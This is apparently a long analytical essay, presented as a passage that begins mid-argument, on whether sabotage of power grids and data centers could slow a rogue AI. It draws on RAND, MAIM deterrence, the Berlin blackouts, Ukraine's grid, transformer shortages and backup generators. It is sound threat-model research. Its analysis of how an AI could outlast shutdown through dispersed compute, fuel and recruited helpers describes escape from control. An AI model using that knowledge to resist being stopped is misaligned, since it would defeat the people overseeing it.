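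This objection is strongest against an AI that is still hiding, because one person reporting it could ruin its plans. Once open conflict began, it would no longer need to hide and could recruit publicly with money or threats. Its helpers could still leave or deceive it, for example by taking its money while working for the other side.

### RAND's assessment of global countermeasures

Governments have far more drastic options than saboteurs do, but those might not work either. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons would have uncertain effects on the AI, cause enormous collateral damage and could start a nuclear war. A global internet shutdown would severely disrupt society and probably remain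 incomplete. Specialized AI programs could target the rogue AI more selectively, but they are speculative and might also escape control. Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had spread around the world, which made prevention more important.

These findings apply to the especially difficult case Vermeer assumed, in which an AI could survive without human maintainers and had spread, or soon would spread, across the world. Vermeer did not assess local measures such as cutting power to data centers, and set aside military strikes on power or compute after a brief look because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. That leaves open whether local disruption could slow an AI that still needed people. Vermeer thought local measures would probably be an essential part of any overall strategy, and that countries that had planned together could respond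 quickly in many places at once.

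## The case that sabotage buys time, and the points in dispute

Some people think physical disruption could not defeat a capable AI but could slow it down, use up more of its resources or give people something to bargain with. During a delay of a few months, people might find the machines the AI was using, get governments to agree on a plan or secure systems it hadn't reached. But the AI could spend the same months building robots and recruiting helpers. Because people need electricity too, the disruption might also slow their response more than it slowed the AI, which would make things worse.

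When the aim is to bargain, as in Mohseni's model, the threat of damage matters more than the damage itself. But the AI has to believe the threat, and it has to expect the damage to stop if it gives people what they want. A government might be able to promise that, but scattered groups of saboteurs could hardly do so, because nobody could speak for all of them.

### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A country that built superintelligence alone and kept control of it might be able to dominate every other country. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rival states would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded.

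They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling an AI project before its owner can use it (Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could reliably check what their rivals were doing.

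The proposal covers only sabotage by states before any AI takeover. States have armies and spies, and the owners of the threatened project can still choose to stop it at that stage. The proposal is therefore poor evidence that civilians could disrupt an AI already in control. The debate about it is more useful for understanding how people would know when to act and what a delay would be worth.

### Knowing when to act

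A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a country could approach superintelligence gradually without ever giving its rivals a clear moment to respond. Hendrycks and his coauthors do propose a red line, the point at which a huge fleet of AIs begins designing the next generation of AI without people. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this stage to last months or years, which would leave time to interrupt it. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

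*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this red line comes very late. An AI that writes ordinary software well can probably do AI research too, so a project could go from permitted to forbidden work almost at once. The plan is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not be able to tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer earlier limits on things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

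Spying might not solve the problem. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, so a rival that only counted chips and data centers could have missed its progress. A country might also see another stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack for no reason. If each side feared that the other was about to make this mistake, each would have a reason to strike first.

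Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may be right, but a rival's progress would still be just as hard to see.

People facing a rogue AI would have a similar problem. They would be most likely to succeed before it acted openly, when they would also be most likely to attack a harmless system.

### What a delay is worth

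The critics doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organizers believed sabotage could do.

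If sabotage only causes delay, the threat of it may not deter anyone. A government that believes its survival depends on superintelligence might accept a delay and carry on. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, make the related point that a country that stops voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that is sabotaged, since it loses the program either way.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if the project continues. Its owners would have to divert money from research to protection. If other states threatened only the riskiest kinds of development, the owners might choose safer ones. If they ignored every warning and fortified their data centers, others would learn how far they were willing to go.

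The argument that sabotage diverts resources applies fairly well to a rogue AI, because any labor, power or equipment it used to guard and repair its sites would be unavailable for expansion. The argument about revealing intentions is of little use once the AI is in open conflict with people.

One online essay estimates the delay with a quantitative model of military attacks on American and Chinese AI computing. In the model, even extensive attacks delayed superintelligence by only about one to five years, and by no more than three if they came in the last year of development. The delays were limited because the supply of new chips kept growing and better algorithms reduced the number a project needed. The defending government could also give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to its leading project, which in some cases canceled most of the delay.

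These results assume that the defending country pays to keep building on schedule. A rogue AI might find it harder to stay on schedule if chipmakers and builders refused to work for it, so the loss could last longer. But the model measures how long it would take to develop a more capable AI, and a rogue AI might not need to become more capable.

### The danger of escalation

Sabotage between states could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. If the United States knew this, it would have less reason to take Chinese threats seriously.

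Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recalls an earlier RAND essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains absolute power. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting and dispersing their own infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making the AI industry more resilient over slowing its progress.

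Data centers that could survive sabotage by a foreign government would also be harder for their own country's citizens to disrupt if people later lost control of an AI. Governments may therefore have to choose between protecting AI infrastructure from one another and keeping it easy to stop, unless they can give trusted operators a way to shut it down that outsiders cannot use.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Delaney multiplies the three to get about 25% and treats this as the chance that such a conflict slows AI by at least six months. But the second estimate already includes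 the delay, so by these numbers the chance of a six-month delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures rest on one person's judgment, though they show that someone can doubt MAIM as a stable arrangement and still expect sabotage to cause real delays.

### Withholding power without damage

Another online essay suggests ways to use the electricity system before anyone needs to sabotage it. Large data centers need permission to connect to the grid, and governments could grant it only to sites that disclose their purpose, pass safety audits and agree to reduce power in an emergency. Governments could also oversee private generators, which might otherwise keep a site running after the grid cut it off.

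Grid operators already interrupt power to large customers for other reasons. In February 2021 the Texas grid operator cut off about 10,500 megawatts of demand at the worst point of an emergency. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, can require cryptocurrency miners to reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to cut its data centers' power use by up to a gigawatt at critical times.

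According to the essay, an AI that had to secure electricity, cooling, fuel and staff before acting openly would need longer to prepare, and people would have more chances to notice. The delay might last months or years, without any damage. But an AI that waited longer could also make people more dependent on it, so the extra time would help only if people used it to find and fix problems.

The essay avoids calling the grid a kill switch because electricity comes from many more places than advanced chips do, and companies can generate their own or move abroad. Cutting power to a data center might also interrupt hospitals, banks or emergency services that use the same building. Governments could abuse their new powers for surveillance or political control. The examples from Texas, Québec and Google are also limited as evidence, because people controlled the grid in all of them. If an AI controlled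 it, people might have no lawful way to use these arrangements.

A writer with a background in conflict research has compared such measures with more desperate ones in a table of 16 "failsafes." Nine, including safer training methods, treaties and limits on access to chips, would preserve modern civilization. The other seven would allow severe damage or collapse so that humanity can survive. For each failsafe, the table lists the harm to people, the ability an AI would need to defeat it, and roughly when AI might have that ability.

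The civilization-preserving measures are mostly available now, but many depend on human cooperation and could soon lose their value. Some of the drastic measures might work for longer but would do terrible harm. A worldwide power shutdown, for example, would put billions of people at risk as water treatment, food storage and hospitals failed. People might reasonably refuse to carry it out, which also makes it a weak threat.

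The table separates an AI's ability to maintain existing solar panels and batteries from its ability to replace them. Maintenance is fairly predictable, so robots might learn it first. Mining and refining the materials for new equipment would be much harder to automate. An AI that still depended on human industry could therefore survive a grid shutdown for some time. The writer guesses that in 10 to 20 years robots will be able to maintain energy and supply chains without people.

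That guess deserves little weight on its own. The writer is not an AI safety researcher, made the table with an AI model's help and expects some entries and dates to be wrong. The writer also wonders whether robots are the right thing to watch, since an AI spread across many small computers might become hard to stop much sooner.

### What separates the three views

Much of the disagreement is about facts of infrastructure, such as how much compute each disruption removes. That depends partly on how dispersed the AI's chips are. If an AI keeps half its compute in five equal sites, losing one removes 10% of its total compute. The loss is only 0.1% if the same half is spread equally over 500 sites. Dispersal helps less if many of the sites share a power supply.

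Restoration time matters just as much, and in past events it has ranged from hours to many months. In a conflict with an AI, restoration time would depend largely on whether the AI could replace repair crews who refused to work for it.

Opinions also differ on how much compute an AI needs. If it needs nearly all its chips to run factories, control robots and improve itself, losing a modest share could hinder it. If it can pursue its most important plans with 1% of its chips, it could still be dangerous after people shut down 90%. The AI might also learn to protect its sites faster than people learn to disrupt them.

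The middle view is most plausible if disruptions remove a noticeable share of compute for months at a time but leave the AI enough to keep operating. All three views could also be right at different times. An AI might depend on people at first, later suffer only delays when they resist, and finally have enough robots to repair everything itself.

### A yardstick for the damage

A simple formula shows how these quantities combine:

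average share of compute offline ≈ disruptions per year × share each removes × restoration time in years.

Suppose people cause 20 disruptions a year, and each removes 0.5% of the AI's compute until it is repaired. If repairs take five days, the average loss over the year is 20 × 0.5% × 5/365, or about 0.14%. If repairs take half a year, the average loss is 5%, about 36 times as large.

Even a constant 5% loss might not matter much, because it would leave the AI less than a month behind if its compute would otherwise double every year. If nobody repaired the damage, though, the losses would keep growing. The same 20 disruptions would remove about 10% of the original compute in the first year and another 10% in the second.

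A low annual average can also include a short, severe loss. If all 20 disruptions happened on the same day and restoration took five days, the AI would lose 10% of its compute for those five days and nothing for the rest of the year. The annual average would still be 0.14%. Such a loss could be valuable if people were ready to act during it, for example by removing the AI from an important network.

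The formula works only for small, independent losses that don't overlap. With 100 disruptions a year, each removing 2% for half a year, it predicts a 100% loss. If the disruptions struck at random, many would affect machines already offline, and the average loss would be closer to 63%. Real disruptions may also not be independent, since a single grid failure could stop several data centers, and damage to many sites at once could leave them all waiting for the same repair crews.

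The formula also assumes that the AI does not adapt. Better protection, faster repairs and relocation would each reduce at least one of the three numbers, so later disruptions would probably do less damage than the first few.

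## What attacks on power grids have achieved

Past attacks on power grids provide some numbers for that formula. Most incidents that power companies report don't interrupt anyone's electricity. A few recent peacetime attacks have cut off tens of thousands of homes, but for days rather than months.

### How often incidents cause outages

American power companies report physical security incidents to the Department of Energy, including theft, vandalism, trespassing and suspicious activity as well as more serious attacks. WECC oversees the reliability of the Western Interconnection, the grid shared by the western United States and parts of Canada and Mexico. Its *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) lists 107 reports for that grid in 2023 and 220 in 2024. WECC attributes most of the increase to one company that reported many more minor incidents. Very few of the 2024 incidents cut off any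 customers or otherwise affected the grid.

These totals don't show that sabotage nearly always fails, because they include people who weren't trying to cause an outage. Someone who steals metal from a substation wants to sell it, and would probably prefer not to interrupt the power supply. A fair success rate would count only the people who were trying to cause an outage.

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which gathers security reports from power companies across North America, sorts incidents into four levels of risk. According to WECC, the vast majority in 2024 were at Level 1, meaning crimes that had no impact on the grid, and far fewer than 1% were at Level 3, the most serious. E-ISAC and the Department of Energy classify incidents differently, so that percentage can't be applied to the 220 western reports.

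Fewer public figures are available for 2025. E-ISAC (2026) reported on the incidents that affected the grid in 2024 and 2025, but restricted access to the report. The secrecy is understandable, since the details might help attackers, but it leaves outsiders with only broad statements. In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), the head of E-ISAC told a congressional subcommittee that physical attacks could disrupt electric service, as past attacks had shown, but that the effects so far had been localized. He also said that no known cyberattack had ever cut off power to customers in North America. Physical attacks have therefore caused more known outages there than cyberattacks have, even though several foreign governments have skilled hackers.

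One of the most serious American attacks, in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for around four days. The outage was a disaster for the county, but it affected fewer than one in 3,000 American electricity customers.

The statistics probably miss many failed plots. Companies share information with E-ISAC voluntarily, and a plot that police stop early may never appear in a company's records. This omission makes attackers look more successful than they are. It also hides how much the grid's safety depends on the police, who might be less able or willing to protect it if an AI had taken control.

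Even incidents that fail cost companies money. WECC notes that as reports increase, companies have to spend more on dealing with them. This somewhat supports the view that disruption could use up an AI's resources, although WECC doesn't estimate the amount spent.

### The Berlin outages

On January 3, 2026, an attack on the grid cut power to about 45,000 households, more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes in the south of Berlin. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW, estimates that about 100,000 people lost power, or roughly one Berliner in 40.

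Crews completed a temporary repair on January 7, about four days after the attack. IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* calls the outage a five-day blackout, perhaps because it spanned five calendar days. It was Berlin's longest since 1945.

The authorities declared a major emergency. Charities and about 40 soldiers helped with the relief effort, and the city promised to pay for residents' hotel rooms. Even so, OSW reports that the districts had too few generators and that there were problems moving patients and finding places for elderly people to stay. These problems arose even though the city was wealthy, its government was working, and the outage was confined to one district.

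A far-left network called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed responsibility, and the authorities confirmed that its statement was genuine. According to OSW, the group wanted to strike at capitalism and reduce pollution. Its statement also objected to AI's energy use. German security services considered it unlikely that a foreign state was involved, despite speculation in some media reports. If they are right, the attack is a clear example of what low-tech sabotage can do.

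The attack is much weaker evidence that people who object to AI's energy use could stop an AI. Neither OSW nor IEEE Spectrum mentions a data center that lost service. A data center in the area could have lost its grid supply without anyone outside noticing, because backup generators might have kept it running. The attack mainly cut power to homes and care homes, which had too little backup power or none.

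An earlier attack, in September 2025, cut off more homes, with IEEE Spectrum reporting 50,000 households without power. OSW says the attack affected a technology park as well as a district in the southeast of the city. The outage must have been shorter, because January's set the postwar record for length. The number of customers who lose power is therefore a poor guide to how long the outage will last, and an attack that cuts off more customers may do less damage overall.

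According to OSW, Vulkangruppe also carried out the March 2024 attack that cut off power to Tesla's car factory near Berlin. Production stopped for about a week. This is the closest of the three cases to an attack on a data center, since it disrupted one large industrial customer. But a data center can run on backup power, which a car factory's production lines normally can't do.

These three attacks took place over 22 months. Police had detained no suspects by the time OSW published its analysis in January 2026, so arrests don't explain why there were so few attacks. The network may have been too small to do more, or may not have wanted to. OSW thinks the January attackers were highly professional, which suggests most volunteers would have achieved less.

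*Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026) reported two more attacks in Germany at the start of September. One damaged a substation in the east, and police were investigating the other, at a substation in the west. The association of German municipal utilities said that the threat was escalating and that the police and intelligence services urgently needed to do more. The utilities have an interest in saying so, because they would otherwise have to pay for more of the protection themselves, but the recent attacks make their concern reasonable.

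### From one district to a whole country

An outage like Berlin's would make little difference to an AI with computers all over Germany. If the country's AI compute were distributed like its population of about 84 million, and the data centers had no backup power, cutting power to 100,000 people would take about 0.12% of the compute offline. A four-day outage would reduce the average compute available over the year by about 0.0013%.

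Keeping 5% of the compute offline all year would mean keeping 42 areas of that size without power at all times. If each outage lasted four days, that would take more than ten successful attacks a day, or about 3,800 a year. That many attacks would require more than 2,000 groups as active as Vulkangruppe, each carrying out a serious attack about every seven months.

This estimate leaves out data centers' backup power, which makes sabotage look too easy. It also assumes that AI compute is distributed like the population, which makes sabotage look too hard, because an outage affecting one very large site could remove much more than 0.12% of compute.

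The estimate also assumes that repairs would stay as fast as they were in January, when crews from a functioning utility had one damaged area to restore. They could hardly keep up with ten new damaged areas a day. If the average outage lasted 40 days instead of four, perhaps because some crews refused to work, about one attack a day would cause the same 5% loss. That would still be an enormous campaign, but it would need a tenth as many attackers.

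Vulkangruppe's record may also be a poor guide to how many people would take part in sabotage against an AI. Its members attacked a city where almost everyone wanted the power to stay on. If most people believed that an AI had taken control and threatened their lives, far more of them might be willing to sabotage the grid, and fewer might report those who did. But people might disagree about whether the danger was real, or decide they needed heat more than they needed to slow the AI.

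### What armed groups have wanted from attacks on energy

Insurgents and terrorists have attacked energy supplies much more often than activists in rich countries have. *Research Note on the Energy Infrastructure Attack Database (EIAD)*, which analyzes attacks by non-state armed groups between 1980 and 2011, reports an average of nearly 400 a year worldwide in the most recent decade covered, up from well under 200 before 1999.

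The database records nearly 400 attacks a year, only about a tenth of the estimate for Germany alone. It also covers much more than power grids. The research note opens with the January 2013 attack on a gas facility at In Amenas, and it lists hijacking, theft and kidnapping for ransom among the ways armed groups make money from energy infrastructure. The count therefore includes attacks that don't interrupt anyone's electricity, such as the kidnapping of an oil engineer.

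The groups' other motives include airing grievances, sending a message to a government and harming a state's economic interests. Insurgents also attack the energy industry for media coverage. An attack can win publicity even if crews repair the damage the same afternoon, so repeated attacks are not good evidence of long outages.

Colombia's guerrillas attacked the electricity system for decades, and researchers have found that they timed attacks to elections. This makes sense if the aim was political pressure, because a blackout of even a few hours just before a vote can embarrass the government or frighten voters, while one six months earlier might be forgotten. The timing doesn't show whether the attacks worked. The largest group, the FARC, signed a peace agreement in 2016 without having taken power, but that is weak evidence about how useful the attacks were, because they were a small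 part of a very long war.

The political effects of the Berlin blackout are easier to trace, and few of them can have pleased the far-left network behind the attack. The mayor faced criticism for making false claims about the relief effort, failing to visit the affected districts and playing tennis on the day of the attack. But OSW thought the far-right AfD benefited from the crisis, because it was the only party to organize coordinated help for residents.

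The attack also gave the government a reason to protect infrastructure better. The German parliament was already considering a law that would make operators of critical infrastructure assess their risks and prepare for sabotage, and OSW expected the blackout to make the law stricter. So attacks that cause only brief outages may make it harder to cause a long one later.

People resisting a rogue AI would have less use for this kind of political pressure. A government can lose votes over a four-day outage and may make concessions to prevent another. An AI that had taken control would not face elections, and an outage that reached only homes might not affect it. The attackers in these cases could achieve some of their aims by frightening people or getting into the news. Saboteurs fighting an AI would have to take a large amount of compute offline and keep it offline for months, which none of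 these groups set out to do.

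## How fast damaged grids are repaired, and why transformers are slow to replace

Berlin's crews finished their temporary repair in about four days. An outage can last much longer if crews need equipment that nobody has in stock. The best-known example is the large power transformer, which often arrives more than two years after a utility orders it. But customers rarely wait that long for electricity, because utilities have several ways to restore service before the new transformer arrives.

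### Why new transformers take so long

A large power transformer has to match the voltages, the load and often the available space at its site, so manufacturers build each one to order. Its core is made of a special steel that wastes little energy as heat, and *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) reports that the mills producing this steel are at capacity. A finished unit can weigh 200 tonnes, so delivery takes special vehicles and a route with strong enough roads and bridges.

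Demand for transformers has grown much faster than production. pv magazine reports that between 2019 and 2025, American demand rose 116% for substation transformers and 274% for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity leaving a power plant. New AI data centers are one cause of this growth, so they are lengthening the wait for transformers that an AI might need after an attack.

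Few companies can make these transformers, and they have been slow to expand. In *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, Chopra and Boucher explain that a transformer manufacturer can take decades to break even. Existing manufacturers have full order books and good margins, so they have little reason to risk money on a new plant. Chopra and Boucher also report shortages of materials and skilled workers.

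Before the pandemic, a large power transformer typically took 7 to 14 months to arrive, according to Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026). Chopra and Boucher put the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks (roughly two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units.

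In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for transformers, citing analysts at the consulting firm PwC. Dunlop was still using that figure in October. The longest waits may not have changed much, since Chopra and Boucher had already found waits of up to 210 weeks, also about four years, when the average was 120 weeks. So the shortage may not be much worse than in 2024, but there is little sign that it has eased.

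New factories should help eventually. POWER Magazine counts nearly $2 billion of investment in transformer production since 2023. Siemens Energy expects to start making large power transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the country's largest plant for them running in Virginia by 2028. Walton (2026) reports in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* that Hitachi is also planning a factory in Mississippi for transformers of those sizes. Production there will start in 2029, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*. But Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers in 2025 fell 30% short of demand. Patel (2026) notes in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* that some transformer parts also have two-year waits.

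Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that there was no shortage. He offered to deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, and blamed the long waits on utilities that buy only from familiar manufacturers. A broker has an interest in saying this, and POWER Magazine found the claim difficult to check. If he is even partly right, a buyer willing to skip the usual approval rules could get a transformer much sooner. An AI running a utility in an emergency might do this.

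Much of the wait for a new transformer is probably time spent behind other orders. If designing, building and delivering one took at most 14 months before the pandemic, this queue accounts for more than half of today's 128 weeks. An AI that controlled the manufacturers could put its own orders first and make everyone else wait longer, but it would still need the steel, parts and skilled workers.

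### Restoring power before the replacement arrives

The lead time for replacing damaged equipment determines how long an outage lasts only if no other equipment can take over its function. Engineers normally design transmission grids to keep working after the loss of any single major component, so a broken transformer may not interrupt anyone's supply. Operators reroute power while they arrange a replacement.

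Other equipment is much quicker to repair. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, a report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, says crews can restore a damaged transmission tower in 8 to 48 hours. Rebuilding an entire overhead line can take five or six weeks.

With a compatible spare, a grid operator can replace a transformer in the time it takes to move and install one, instead of waiting months for a new one. Austria's grid operator has reduced its large power transformers to four standard designs, so one spare can serve many substations. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same voltage levels from the Soviet grid. Many other donated transformers needed extra engineering work before Ukraine could use them.

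Few utilities can afford a spare for everything, so the IEA recommends regional stockpiles and agreements to lend equipment and crews. It warns that recovery can take months longer if countries don't start negotiating until after the damage. A utility can also refurbish an old transformer or temporarily accept one that doesn't quite meet its normal standards.

Mobile generators can supply the most important buildings in the meantime. Between 2022 and 2025, the European Union sent Ukraine about 11,500 generators and the United States sent more than 3,600. The largest European ones could run a hospital, but a 100-megawatt AI data center would need at least 100 of them. Russia, whose grid Ukraine is attacking, also relies on mobile generators and stockpiled equipment, according to Stanovych (2026), *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*.

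If there still isn't enough electricity, operators can ration it by switching neighborhoods off in turn for a few hours at a time. This gives most people some power every day and prevents the shortage from becoming a total blackout.

### When the spares and crews run out

These measures work well for limited damage and much less well for widespread damage. Suppose a disaster disables 50 transformers that the grid can't do without. If the utility has 50 suitable spares and can install each within two weeks, the average restoration time is at most two weeks. If it has only 40 and the last ten sites have to wait 128 weeks for new units, the average rises to about 27 weeks:

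(40 × 2 + 10 × 128) / 50 ≈ 27.

Almost all of that comes from the ten sites without a spare. The utility would probably supply many of them another way, for instance by taking transformers from less important places or diverting new ones meant for other projects. But each transformer used this way leaves fewer for the remaining sites. Rerouting is also limited, because the remaining lines can carry only so much power. Crews also have to choose between sites when many fail at once.

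Puerto Rico had one of the longest power restorations on record. Hurricane Maria destroyed transmission lines across the island in 2017 and left 1.6 million customers without power. Full restoration took nearly a year, according to the IEA. Puerto Rico can't import electricity from neighboring grids, and a storm does far more widespread damage than a few saboteurs could. Still, its experience shows that a grid can stay partly broken for many months even when nobody is trying to stop the repairs. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that limited supplies of replacement equipment slowed recovery in American exercises that simulated large attacks on the grid.

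### Ukraine's grid under bombardment

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system for more than four years, and crews have repaired it throughout. Before 2022 Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of dispatchable capacity, which comes from power plants that operators can turn up or down as needed. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) reports that occupation and damage removed 19 gigawatts in the first year of the war, and that further attacks left 12 gigawatts in spring 2024.

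Ukraine then recovered surprisingly quickly. It restored 3 gigawatts before the next winter, and by October 2025 the energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts available for the cold months. From June to September 2025, in the fourth year of bombardment, the country sold more electricity abroad than it bought, partly because demand is lower in summer.

The recovery did not last through the following winter. By mid-January 2026, after a new wave of attacks, Ukraine had roughly 11 gigawatts of capacity against 18 gigawatts of demand. Some areas, including parts of Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours a day or more. In 2025, Ukrainian households went without electricity for 1,951 hours, or about 22% of the year. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) points out that the system still did not collapse.

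Help from abroad is part of the reason. Since December 2024 Ukraine has been able to import up to 2.1 gigawatts from its European neighbors in winter, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. It has also built many small power sources of its own. The IEA estimates that Ukrainians have added 1.5 gigawatts of rooftop solar since the invasion, and in 2025 the energy company DTEK opened batteries at six sites that together can power 600,000 homes for two hours.

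Attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7% of its dispersed capacity. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of small plants, since an army gains more by hitting a big plant. Small plants are also better suited to hospitals than to AI. The new rooftop solar might average 200 megawatts over a year, enough for about two large AI sites. The batteries could run one 100-megawatt site for about four hours.

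Ukraine's energy system is in poor condition again in late 2026. In August the energy minister said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80% of the country's generating capacity since 2022, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. That total presumably includes plants that have since been repaired. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that Ukraine had completed only 47% of its planned winter preparations by September. In October, President Zelensky counted 76 attacks on electricity, oil and gas facilities in one week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*.

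Crews can still restore service to large numbers of people within days. Mukhina's *Now on the 1,657th day* (2026) reports that DTEK reconnected more than 900,000 homes in a week in late summer. In November, repairs around Kyiv took four days, about as long as in Berlin, according to Mukhina's *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (2026). But new strikes often damaged equipment before crews finished repairing it, and almost 700,000 families across the country had no power.

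Power plants take far longer to rebuild. EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* reported in November that many damaged plants would not return until at least the summer of 2027. Reconnecting a neighborhood does little to end rationing if the country can't generate enough electricity for everyone. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that most regions had round-the-clock outage schedules at the start of December, and that the energy minister said Russia was attacking repair crews.

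The research group DiXi expects Ukraine's electricity shortage to last until the end of March 2027 even without major new strikes. Its forecast, reported in Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026), is that up to 12% of the electricity people need this winter could be missing, and that the gap could reach 6.7 gigawatts at the worst hours. That would be terrible for people in unheated apartments, but after nearly five years of war the grid would still supply close to nine-tenths of the electricity the country needs.

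### What a small group could not reproduce

According to Ukraine's energy ministry, Russia attacked the country's energy infrastructure 4,500 times in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. That is more than 12 attacks a day, compared with Vulkangruppe's three in 22 months. A small group without missiles also couldn't wreck power stations from hundreds of kilometers away, and it would find returning to a damaged site harder once the site had guards.

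Even as much damage to the grid as an army can do might not be enough to defeat an AI. If an AI's data centers had no backup power and lost electricity as often as Ukrainian households did in 2025, an average of 22% of its compute would be offline. If its compute would otherwise double every year, that loss would leave it a little over four months behind.

The IEA stresses that Ukraine's crews had to repair damage faster than attacks could cause it, and that utilities did better when they kept skilled engineers on staff. An AI without willing crews or foreign help might recover more slowly, so Ukraine's experience is better evidence that a small group could destroy little than that an AI could rebuild quickly.

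### Who gets power first

Ukraine gives some electricity users priority during shortages. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians now face 12-16 hours without power daily as grid buckles* describes how, in December 2025, operators switched households off several times a day and set separate limits for large factories. Officials also keep lists of critical facilities, such as hospitals and waterworks, that they try to supply first. When the government reviewed these lists, it freed at least 800 megawatts, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. That is enough to run eight 100-megawatt AI sites.

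Even in the worst weeks of January 2026, Ukraine could meet about 60% of its electricity demand. An AI that controlled rationing would probably need only a small part of that supply for its data centers, so a shortage that severe could hurt people well before it reduced the AI's compute.

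## How data centers cope with lost power, lost cooling and direct damage

A data center usually keeps running when it loses grid power. Most sites have batteries, generators and fuel, and if these fail, a cloud company can often move work to another building. These precautions work well against accidents but worked much less well in 2026, when armies attacked data centers in two wars.

### When the grid supply fails

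When grid power fails, batteries take over within a fraction of a second, so the computers run without a break. The batteries usually last one to 15 minutes. Meanwhile, diesel generators start, typically within 10 to 15 seconds, and switches connect the building to them. The remaining battery time allows for a second attempt if a generator fails to start.

After that, a data center can run only as long as its fuel lasts. A large generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel, so a 100-megawatt site burns about 25,000 liters an hour, or 600,000 liters (roughly 17 road tankers) a day. Many data centers store enough for one or two days. Without deliveries, such a site would have run out about halfway through Berlin's four-day outage or sooner.

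With fuel deliveries it could run much longer, though not indefinitely. Manufacturers often rate standby generators for no more than about 200 hours a year, and Ukrainian households went without power for nearly ten times that long in 2025. An AI could ignore the rating and accept more breakdowns if it had mechanics to fix them. Backup power would still make a big difference in a country like Ukraine, where many outages last hours. With enough fuel and working generators, an AI there might have lost very little of its compute.

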